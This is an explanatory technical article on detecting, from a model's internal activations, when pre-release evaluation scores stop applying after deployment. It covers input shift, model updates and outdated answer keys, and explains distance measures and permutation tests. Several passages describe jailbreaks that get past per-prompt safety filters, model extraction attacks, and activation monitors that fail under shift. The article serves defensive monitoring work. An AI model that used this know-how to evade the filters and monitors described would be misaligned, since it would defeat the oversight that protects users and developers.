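# Detecting when a deployed model's evaluation results no longer apply, using its internal representations

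## When does an evaluation result stop applying to a deployed model?

An evaluation measures how well an AI model performs on a fixed set of inputs, usually before release. Developers use the score to decide whether to release the model, and regulators have begun to rely on it too. The score can stop applying after release because people send the model other kinds of requests, the developer updates it, and parts of the answer key go out of date. Checking whether the score still applies requires labels, which are judgements of whether each new response was right or acceptable, but nobody produces labels for most real use. One proposed substitute is to compare the numbers the model computes internally on real requests with those it computed on the evaluation's inputs, or to compare two versions of the model in the same way. A large difference would be treated as a warning that the old score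 no longer applies.

### What a score refers to

An evaluation result is a model's average score over a set of inputs, where each answer might score 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The result holds for one set of evaluation data and one configuration. The configuration is everything that determines how the model runs: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), the tools it can call, and its sampling and reasoning settings.

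Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a safety test's harm rate depends on the model and on how testers try to elicit harm, score responses and sample them. She cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. That number matters most for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

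### Three ways a result lapses

A deployed model's average score depends on which inputs arrive, which configuration handles them, and what counts as a right answer. Any of these can change without the others.

Input shift is a change in the requests a deployed model receives. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It attributed this partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. The mix also changes from day to day. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. These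 figures don't measure accuracy, but they show how quickly a fixed set of test questions can stop resembling the requests users send.

Model change is a change in the weights or the configuration. For example, a company may build its support assistant on a model that the provider later updates under the same name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists this among the ordinary causes, along with businesses retraining a model for a specialised task and operators shortening or disabling its step-by-step reasoning to save money. He cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

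Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. For example, the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" has changed from China to India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five widely used factuality benchmarks against current facts. Among the questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% had an outdated answer in the key by July 2025. Those percentages are approximate, since an automated search pipeline supplied the current facts and human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of its answers accurate. When the key is outdated, a model can keep its benchmark score while misinforming users by answering "China", or be marked wrong for answering "India". GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for up-to-date answers on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

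The simplest kind of input shift is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. "Concept drift" has a less settled meaning. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, including covariate shift, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) introduces "pure covariate drift" for cases where only the inputs change. The narrower sense of concept drift, a change in the right answers to given inputs, is more useful for monitoring because a change in the inputs leaves traces in unlabelled data, while a change in the right answers may leave none.

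### How 88% becomes 74%

Suppose a model gets 95% of short summaries right and 60% of tax calculations with several steps. Four fifths of the evaluation data are short summaries, but in real use most requests are tax calculations.

| Request type | Accuracy | Share of evaluation data | Share of deployment data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall score | | 88% | 74% |

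Suppose a model is 95% accurate on one type of input and 60% accurate on another. If the first type makes up 80% of the evaluation and the second makes up 20%, the model's score is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 60 = 88. If the proportions in deployment are 40% and 60%, its score is 0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 60 = 74. The score is 14 points lower in deployment, although the model's weights and its accuracy on each type are unchanged.

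The gap also equals the share of requests that moved from A to B (0.40) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two types (35 points). A measure of how far the inputs have moved captures only the first number. If the model had been 88% accurate on both types, the same movement would not have changed the score, and an alert would have been a false alarm. If all the traffic had moved to type A instead, the score would have risen to 95%.

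Anyone who knows the shares and the per-type accuracies can correct the old score by counting each type A result at half weight (0.40/0.80) and each type B result at triple weight (0.60/0.20). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the general form of this correction and its main condition, which is that every kind of input that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of occurring in the evaluation. Otherwise its weight is infinite. The division into types must also be fine enough. If the tax questions people ask in deployment are harder than those in the test, the 60% accuracy is wrong for deployment, and so is the corrected score.

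Measured scores do change with the test data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, grouped test questions by the year they came from and ran the same models on each year. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on later years of a citation-prediction task and better on later years of a task about news articles. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, older scores were worse predictors of a new year's score. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to twelve. An evaluation's age is evidently worth tracking, but it does not show whether the old score is too high or too low. Either a changed mix of questions or harder questions of the same kind could also produce the same curves.

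### Why a clean result needs a linking assumption

The example gave the accuracy on both types, which made it possible to calculate the 14-point gap. Without those accuracies, the score in use could be almost anything. This problem is most serious for safety tests, where the hoped-for result is no failures.

Kaur gives the general argument. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution of deployment inputs, and suppose the model produces harmful outputs on every request in some region A and nowhere else. A can be arbitrarily rare under Q and arbitrarily common under P, so a clean test on Q places no upper limit on the harm rate under P. For example, suppose A makes up 0.1% of Q and 90% of P. A test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, misses A entirely with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. The testers then report no harmful outputs and, by the standard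 calculation, a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate. That limit is correct for Q, but the harm rate in deployment is 90%. Drawing more prompts from Q would tighten the limit for Q but still wouldn't limit the harm rate under P.

Applying a test result to deployment requires an assumption that connects the two distributions. For example, if no kind of request were more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the harm rate in use could be at most ten times the rate in testing. More refined bounds need only weaker assumptions. But assuming that the inputs are similar is not enough. In the textbook's counterexample, the pictures given to a cat-and-dog classifier stay the same, but every label flips. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish this case from one in which nothing changed.

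Assuming covariate shift rules out the flipped labels by definition, but it does not guarantee that an evaluation result still applies. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that have labelled examples from an old distribution and only unlabelled ones from a new one. It considers three assumptions: the two sets of inputs are similar, some available classifier does well on both, and covariate shift holds. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions no longer guarantee success. The paper also gives pairs of tasks that look identical in the data the learner has, where reweighting the old examples greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. These theorems are about training a classifier, so they do not transfer directly to an evaluator scoring a finished one. Kaur's argument does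 cover the evaluator's case, and it also holds under covariate shift, because a request in region A can be equally harmful under Q and P.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should not treat a benchmark average as a guarantee for a model's intended use unless someone can justify the connection between the two. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible conversations does not establish that future conversations will follow it. Kaur found that two public safety benchmarks differ considerably from ordinary chat traffic, so the connection should not be taken for granted.

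### Layers, activations and the two comparisons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which combines information across tokens and produces new vectors. The vector at a given layer is called the model's activation, or internal representation, at that layer. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

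A model's weights stay fixed during use, while its activations vary with the input. Inputs that the model processes in similar ways tend to have nearby activations, so the distance between activations might carry information about performance. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the existing model further on new data, so the same prompt generally produces different activations afterward.

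To detect input shift, a monitor runs the evaluation data and the deployment data through the same model and measures how far apart the two sets of activation vectors are, with one vector per input. To detect model change, it runs a fixed list of prompts through both versions of the model and compares the activations prompt by prompt. Because the prompts are identical, user traffic cannot cause any difference found this way. An update and a change in traffic often coincide, and comparing the new model on new requests with the old model on old requests would mix the two causes. Each comparison therefore has to hold either the model or the inputs fixed.

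Neither comparison detects concept drift on its own. An unchanged model produces the same activations for the question about the most populated country before and after India overtakes China, so evaluators need an updated label to detect that the answer is now wrong.

### Why watch activations, and what else could do the job

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that labels for deployed models are often late or missing, and that practitioners commonly track shifts in the data instead. They add that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. In the worked example, that effect is the missing 35 points. One reason to monitor activations is that they are at least a step closer to the model's behaviour than raw inputs are. Another is that running the model computes them anyway, so a monitor only has to store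 and compare them. But outside evaluators of closed models and customers who use a model through an API cannot do this because, as Kaplan points out, they have no access to its internals.

Activations may also change before outputs do, which could give early warning, but this has not been shown to hold generally. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice containing a growing share of subtly harmful examples. Readings from its activations shifted steadily as that share grew. With reasoning switched on, its answers stayed indistinguishable from those of a version trained on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason first, readings and answers shifted together. Kaplan also describes earlier work by Nghiem and colleagues in which internal drift became detectable at about the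 same point in training as misaligned answers.

A fixed model computes its activations from the input, so they hold no information about a request that the full input lacks. If activations have an advantage, it is that they arrange requests by features the model uses, so a simple distance between activations might track the performance gap more closely than a simple distance between texts. Experiments need to test this hypothesis against three alternatives.

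One approach is to monitor the input text. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured shifts in real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. One of their measures, MAUVE, compares two sets of texts after a separate model has turned them into vectors, and values near 0 mean a large shift. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places. Models fine-tuned on one set of prompts lost on average 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models fine-tuned on prompts from the target setting. This figure compares two models rather than measuring a drop in one model's score, but it suggests that shifts measurable from text alone can affect performance. Because text monitoring looks only at inputs, it requires no access to the model but cannot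 detect changes to it.

Another approach is to monitor outputs, such as the model's confidence in its answers. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares this with monitoring inputs, using a model that interprets tissue images. Input shift gave early warning but did not always come with worse performance. A confidence measure that needs no labels tracked the decline more directly. This result comes from one specialised model, but the case for monitoring activations depends on their doing better than output measures like this one.

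Activation monitors can themselves go wrong when the inputs shift. Many rely on a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another. Although the model had not changed, the probe scored only 63.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A modified probe scored 75.3.

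The remaining alternative is to run the evaluation again. Repeating it on the old data can catch a change in the model, but in the worked example, where the inputs shifted, it would return 88% again. Evaluating the model on current requests directly tests whether the result still applies, but requires new labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to reduce the labeling needed by combining a small number of human labels with another model's predictions. One of its tests follows a medical model as questions from another field are gradually mixed into its inputs. Thomas and colleagues found that the most recent year's evaluation was the best single-year predictor of the next year's score for both GPT-5.6 models. An activation monitor is therefore worth using if it detects that a result no longer applies sooner or at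 lower cost than a modest, regularly refreshed set of labels does.

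## How is the distance between two sets of activations measured?

A request of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activation vectors in a model with 32 layers. A monitor usually reduces these to one vector per input, then applies a formula for the distance between the two sets of vectors. The reduction matters as much as the formula. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) note that a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, can give different results on the same data depending on how the analyst represents it.

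### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the sample

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how much the choice of layer can matter by comparing a probe on an early layer with one on a middle layer. It scores them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of another (0.5 is guessing). The middle-layer probe scored 0.933 at separating harmful from harmless prompts and 0.792 at separating two harmless collections of text. The early-layer probe scored 0.643 and 0.866 on the same tasks, so it mostly detected topic.

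If distances follow the same pattern, those measured at an early layer would respond mostly to changes of subject. That suits a capability score that depends on the mix of summaries and tax questions, but it could produce many false alarms for a safety score. Using the middle layer would not solve this problem, since 0.792 is still far above guessing.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a small classifier on each layer to separate ordinary prompts from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and reports the results layer by layer. This approach requires labelled examples of the change being detected, which a monitor for unknown changes doesn't have. Testing 32 layers separately would also make such a monitor more likely to raise a false alarm than testing one, unless each layer had a stricter threshold.

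The simplest way to get one vector from many tokens is to keep the vector at the last token of the prompt. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. Averaging over all tokens instead can dilute differences between prompts. For example, if a 900-token system prompt comes before a 100-token user request, the activations on the system prompt are the same for every request, so averaging over all 1,000 tokens shrinks any difference between requests to a tenth of its size. Averaging over only the user's tokens avoids this, but one unusual sentence in a long document still barely changes the average.

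Both methods also discard the order of events within the prompt. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) hypothesizes that this order reveals jailbreaks. It measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction at each position, computed at a middle layer, and uses the trend of that uncertainty along the prompt instead of its average. If the hypothesis is right, two sets of prompts could have similar averages but differ in the trends that reveal jailbreaks.

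If the deployed model has a system prompt that the evaluation lacked, the evaluators also need to rerun the evaluation data with that prompt before comparing activations.

### Five distances along one direction

Activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the formulas are easiest to follow with one number per input. We can get that number by projecting each vector onto a fixed direction, like measuring how far north each point on a map lies. Suppose the projected values are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for the evaluation inputs and mean 0.5 for the deployment inputs. The distribution has shifted by half a standard deviation, and the two still overlap heavily.

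**Maximum mean discrepancy.** The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar inputs are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Similarity comes from a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between the vectors and σ, the width, controls how quickly similarity fades. If x and x′ are evaluation vectors and y and y′ are deployment vectors, then

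MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

When the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. In the example, with σ = 1, the average similarity is about 0.577 within either set and 0.554 across them, so MMD² is about 0.047. The result depends on the width σ, because a very small σ makes almost every pair look unrelated and a very large one makes almost every pair look alike. A common rule is to set σ to the median distance between points.

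**Fréchet distance.** This distance summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its square is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the second term is the squared difference between the standard deviations. The example has equal standard deviations, which leaves 0.5² = 0.25. Any difference beyond means and covariances has no effect on the result. If half the deployment values were −1 and half were +1, their mean would be 0 and their variance 1, and the Fréchet distance from the evaluation data would be zero although the two distributions look nothing alike.

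**Wasserstein distance.** The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance the evaluation points must move to match the distribution of the deployment points. Here each point moves 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. In one dimension, calculating it only requires sorting both samples and pairing them in order. The sliced Wasserstein distance extends this method to many dimensions by projecting the vectors onto many random directions, computing the one-dimensional distance along each, and averaging the results.

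The **total variation** between densities p and q is ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx. It equals the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the example, the difference is largest for the event "the value exceeds 0.25", because the two curves cross at 0.25. About 40.1% of evaluation values and 59.9% of deployment values exceed it, so total variation is about 0.197.

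In a **classifier test**, the analyst trains a classifier to tell evaluation activations from deployment activations and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. If the two sets are the same size, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2. In the example, this is about 60%, achieved by checking whether a value exceeds 0.25. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best one, so its accuracy tends to understate the distance.

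Wasserstein-1, MMD and total variation are versions of the same formula. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes it as choosing a class of functions, finding the function whose average differs most between the two distributions, and reporting that difference. For Wasserstein-1, the class contains every function whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. For MMD, it contains functions of limited size built from the kernel. For total variation, it contains every function with values between 0 and 1.

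The five numbers from the example are not on a common scale. Multiplying every activation by ten would raise Wasserstein-1 to 5 and the squared Fréchet distance to 25, but leave total variation and the best accuracy unchanged. MMD would stay the same only if the kernel width also grew tenfold. A threshold such as "raise an alert above 0.3" is therefore meaningful only for a fixed layer, scaling and formula.

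### Turning a distance into a p-value

Two finite samples almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same distribution. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the mathematics behind MMD, notes that the measured discrepancy between them may therefore be non-zero. Detecting a real change requires knowing how large a distance chance alone would produce.

A permutation test finds out by shuffling. Suppose the monitor has 100 evaluation vectors and 100 deployment vectors, and measures an MMD² of 0.047 between them. It pools all 200, deals them at random into two groups of 100, and computes MMD² again. It repeats this 999 times. If both sets came from one distribution, the original division was just another random deal, and its distance should not stand out. The p-value is

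(1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 2 of the 999 shuffles reach 0.047, the p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.003. A monitor that alerts when the p-value is 0.05 or less will do so in at most 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

The permutation test works for any of the five measures and doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) explains that other MMD tests take their threshold from a worst-case bound, whereas the permutation test estimates it from the data and so should do better when the distributions are easy.

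Shuffling assumes that the inputs are independent. A thousand messages from fifty users don't meet this assumption, because each user tends to return to the same subjects. Shuffling the messages individually would separate messages from the same user and make chance differences look smaller than they are, which leads to false alarms. Keeping each user's messages together during the shuffle avoids most of the problem.

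Recomputing the similarity of every pair of inputs for each shuffle would be slow. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) reports that the computation for an MMD permutation test scales with the square of the total number of inputs, times the number of dimensions, times the number of shuffles. Berruz Chungata and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to compute the similarities once and shuffle only the set labels.

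### What changes in thousands of dimensions

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives typical sizes for some of the models it studies. An activation vector has about 4,096 coordinates. It can be rewritten as a longer list of about 16,384 sparse features, of which only around 100 are nonzero for any given input. The distances behave very differently at this scale.

| Measure | Value in the example | Computing cost, N inputs per set and d dimensions | Main difficulty when d is large |
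| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD² | 0.047 | d × N² | A shift in a few directions is diluted |
| Squared Fréchet | 0.25 | d² × N + d³ | Millions of covariances to estimate |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.5 | N³ + d × N² | Sample needs grow exponentially with d |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.5 | d × N + N log N per direction | Random directions mostly miss a narrow shift |
| Total variation | 0.197 | No practical direct estimate | Always 1 between two raw samples |
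| Classifier accuracy | 60% | Depends on the classifier | Uses up data for training |

Total variation can't usefully be measured directly from samples of activations. Two samples of continuous vectors almost never share a vector, so comparing them directly gives the maximum distance, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes, even if both samples came from the same source. Estimating the densities first would avoid this, but the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In practice, the classifier test is the way to estimate total variation.

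Wasserstein distance can be computed in high dimensions but is hard to estimate accurately. Its typical error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of inputs and d is the dimension, so halving the error takes about 2^d times as many inputs, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. *Computational Optimal Transport* notes that the relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data actually vary. If activations lie close to a surface with few dimensions, the error therefore shrinks faster than it would with d = 4,096. MMD's error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension, and halving it takes only four times as many inputs.

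MMD's small error is of little use if the distance itself is smaller. Suppose the shift of 0.5 affects one of 4,096 coordinates and the rest are independent noise with variance 1. The squared distance between two points averages 8,192, and the shift adds 0.25 to it. An analyst who knew the direction of the shift would need about 63 inputs in each set to detect it 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. MMD on the full vectors would need roughly 1,800 in each set, even with a sensible kernel width. Real activations are not independent noise, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

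MMD can also miss some kinds of change. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* reports a result by Zhu and Shao for data with far more dimensions than samples. In that setting, MMD permutation tests mainly detect differences in the mean of each coordinate and in the sum of the coordinates' variances. If every coordinate keeps its own distribution and only the relations between coordinates change, the test can miss the change. A monitor that compares a few hundred requests in 4,096 dimensions also has far more dimensions than samples.

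Both terms of the Fréchet distance are hard to estimate from a small sample. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a sample of 1,000 inputs can't determine. The means are noisy too. With 1,000 inputs in each set and the same independent noise, the squared distance between the two sample means averages about 8.2 when nothing has changed, compared with a true shift of 0.25. A permutation test would still control false alarms, because the noise inflates the distance in every shuffle too, but the noise would make the shift hard to detect.

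Reducing the dimension before measuring distance is an old approach. *Failing Loudly* (2018) set out the standard procedure for machine-learning systems, which is to compress the data into a smaller representation and then run a two-sample test. Sliced Wasserstein reduces the data to one dimension at a time by projecting it onto individual directions. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran, 2025) proved that a permutation test built on this distance can detect differences that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and that no test can improve on this rate for the two families studied, multinomial distributions and distributions with bounded support. The test also doesn't require choosing a kernel width. However, its power depends on how many directions it uses. In the 4,096-dimension example, the shift of 0.5 averages only about 0.006 along a random direction.

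One option is to learn the direction from the data. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) proposes this because kernel tests and ordinary Wasserstein tests are both weak in high dimensions, and the classifier test does much the same thing. However, the data used to find the direction can't also serve as independent evidence that the sets differ, because a flexible enough method finds some direction that separates any two samples. Analysts therefore usually split the data, learning on one part and testing on the other. In *LOTTERY*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that splitting works badly when reference data are plentiful but only a handful of new inputs have arrived, as happens when someone wants an early warning. Their method learns from the reference data instead.

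Computing time can also determine which distance to use. Doubling the number of inputs makes MMD take four times as long to compute and, for large samples, exact Wasserstein distance about eight times as long. Tan and colleagues reduce computing time by splitting the data into batches. They measure each training batch's distance to a batch known to be normal and to a batch of new data, then run an ordinary t-test on the differences between the two distances. Based on simulations with 5,000 points in 100 dimensions, they recommend a batch size of one to two times the number of batches, for example 50 batches of 100.

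### Rare changes and the 2026 hidden-state test

The examples so far moved every deployment input. Often only a few requests are new, and then all the distances shrink. If 5% of deployment inputs come from a new source that doesn't overlap with the old one, total variation is 0.05 and the best possible classifier is right only 52.5% of the time. MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of new inputs, so going from 10% to 5% cuts it to a quarter.

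*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies a two-sample test to a language model's hidden states (its activations) to detect attacks on a deployed model. The paper's motivation is that most safety filters inspect one prompt at a time, and attackers who refine a jailbreak over many attempts can evade even the strongest of them. The test instead checks whether the distribution of a batch of incoming prompts differs from that of a reference set known to be free of attacks. It needs no examples of attacks, and it is adaptive, meaning that it learns from the data where to look for a difference.

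On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also returns the features of activation space where the two sets differ. Based on these features, jailbreaks fall into two groups, prompts that wrap the request in scaffolding and prompts that make it directly. The two groups lie along nearly perpendicular directions, which conflicts with the idea that a single "refusal direction" accounts for how a model handles harmful requests. Monitoring only one direction is also a practical problem, because movement along a perpendicular one would barely change the reading.

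The same two groups appear among harmless prompts, so a batch could drift without any attack if more ordinary users started pasting their requests into elaborate templates. The located features would at least let a reviewer see what kind of prompt had become more common, which the distance alone would not.

*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) presents SPARKER, a test that learns where two datasets differ and still gives a valid p-value. SPARKER places a few Gaussian bumps (five by default) in the representation space, and training moves them towards regions where the new data are denser or sparser than the reference. The bumps start wide, so that training can search broadly, and narrow during training. Their combined height estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, and the test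 statistic measures how much better this estimate fits the new data than assuming no difference.

The bumps also fit chance fluctuations, so the researchers repeated the whole training on 300 samples containing no anomalies and compared the real statistic with those results. This method doesn't require splitting the data, but it does require training the detector hundreds of times.

In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues had a Llama 3 model generate lines in the style of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, mixed them into samples of 1,000 lines, and turned each line into a vector of 384 numbers. When 5% of the lines were generated, SPARKER detected the mixture almost every time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its detection rate was at least five times that of the alternatives, which included MMD. Two of the bumps had settled on stock openings that the model overused, one of which never occurs in the poem.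 In a test on images with 1,000 dimensions and only 1% anomalies, SPARKER's detection rate fell to 46%. They note that ordinary classifier tests lose power when anomalies are rare.

### A simpler detector on API traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses plain MMD on a related problem. In a model extraction attack, someone sends many queries to a model's API to train a copy from the answers. Each query can look harmless, so the detector compares windows of 1,500 queries with past normal traffic. A small separate model turns the text of each query into a vector, so the detector doesn't use the target model's activations. It averages MMD² over four kernel widths and 20 random batches of normal queries. The alert threshold is the 95th percentile of distances between pairs of normal batches.

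Across fourteen pairings of attack and normal queries, the method raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal windows. It caught 59.0% of windows in which attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. The best competing method at 5% scores each query by its distance from the normal average. It caught 70.5% of those windows but raised false alarms on 14.2% of normal windows.

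A 95th-percentile threshold should give about 5% false alarms, but the observed rate is 0.3%. This is probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 comparisons, while the threshold was set using single comparisons, which vary more. As a result, the detector probably misses some attacks that it would catch if the threshold were set using scores averaged the same way.

Sample size made the largest difference. In a separate run on five of the pairings, Liu and colleagues reduced the window from 1,500 queries to 100, and detection at the 5% level fell from 74.4% to 1.2%. The choice of embedding model mattered less, though detection at that level still ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% across five models. The reference set also had to be clean, because the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7% when attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly normal reference data.

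These results make MMD on text embeddings a serious baseline for any monitor that reads hidden states. The ICML test and Liu's detector target different attacks and were run on different data, so their results don't show which representation is better. Neither work measured whether the model's accuracy or safety score had changed on the flagged batches.

### What a significant p-value leaves open

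A p-value measures how surprising a distance would be if the two distributions were identical. It depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample, so with enough data even a tiny difference gives a very small p-value. If the deployment mean had moved by 0.01 standard deviations instead of 0.5, the best possible classifier would be right 50.2% of the time. But with a million inputs in each set, a simple comparison of the means would typically give a p-value of around 10⁻¹², which looks far more alarming than the 0.003 from 100 inputs and a shift fifty times as large.

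A large p-value is just as easy to misread. With ten inputs in each set, the same comparison would miss even the shift of 0.5 about four times in five. A monitor should therefore report the distance, the sample size, and the smallest shift it could have detected along with the p-value.

None of these distances measures performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for testing separately whether the data have changed at all and whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, such as five percentage points. The second test generally requires new labels. Their paper is about clinical prediction models, but the distinction also applies to language models.

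The first test also starts from the assumption that both sets have the same distribution. This is unlikely to be true of evaluation data and real requests on any day, so a large enough sample would give a significant p-value even on the day of release.

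## Do evaluation data differ from real use from the start?

Evaluation data almost always differ from real use from the start. People who build evaluations write prompts to measure one ability or provoke one kind of failure, while users write to get something done. Comparing the model's activations on evaluation prompts with those on user prompts will therefore show a large distance on the day of release, before anything has changed. Whoever runs a monitor needs to know this baseline distance to interpret later readings. A large baseline may also mean that the evaluation score never described the deployed model well.

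### Safety benchmarks and ordinary chat traffic

Kaur compared prompts from two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations that volunteers held with chatbots on a public website. She turned each prompt into one vector using weighted word counts and another using a small sentence-embedding model. Prompts within a benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18 by word counts and 0.19 by embeddings. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 by word counts and 0.055 by embeddings.

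If the benchmark prompts were a random sample of real queries, the two averages would be roughly equal. But the averages would differ even if the prompts were real queries, if they covered only a narrow part of real use. For example, 500 tax questions from real traffic would resemble each other more than they resemble other queries. The benchmarks do seem narrow. Distances between AdvBench and HarmBench ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, and distances from the benchmarks to real queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020. The two benchmarks are therefore about as far from each other as from ordinary traffic, so passing both is not much better evidence about ordinary traffic than passing one.

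These vectors describe the text of the prompts, not an evaluated model's activations, which could be closer together or further apart depending on the layer. LMSYS-Chat-1M also covers only ordinary use. Real traffic includes attempts at misuse and deliberate attacks, which AdvBench may resemble closely, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would settle whether it does, and she considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Developers using her reporting template give a separate distance to each component of deployment, because a single distance to all traffic would mostly reflect ordinary requests, which safety benchmarks are not meant to test.

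### Collections of real conversations also differ

Testing on recorded conversations instead of invented prompts would not eliminate the baseline difference between evaluation data and real use. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) compared seven public collections of conversations between people and language models. They removed placeholders that could give away the collection, hid the assistants' replies, and trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to identify which collection each conversation came from. The probe was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The opening message provided most of the information. In a test with three collections, accuracy was 72.5% with all of the user's messages and 68.8% with only the first.

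With two collections, this is the classifier test, and its accuracy gives a lower limit on total variation (twice the accuracy, minus 1).

| Pair of collections | Accuracy | Total variation, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two releases of WildChat | 62.8% | 0.26 |
| Two collections from Chatbot Arena | 77.4% | 0.55 |
| Two collections of conversations that users shared | 86.8% | 0.74 |
| Shared conversations and conversations by paid crowdworkers | 97.1% | 0.94 |

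Even two releases from the same project differ noticeably, so no public dataset can stand in for a particular product's traffic.

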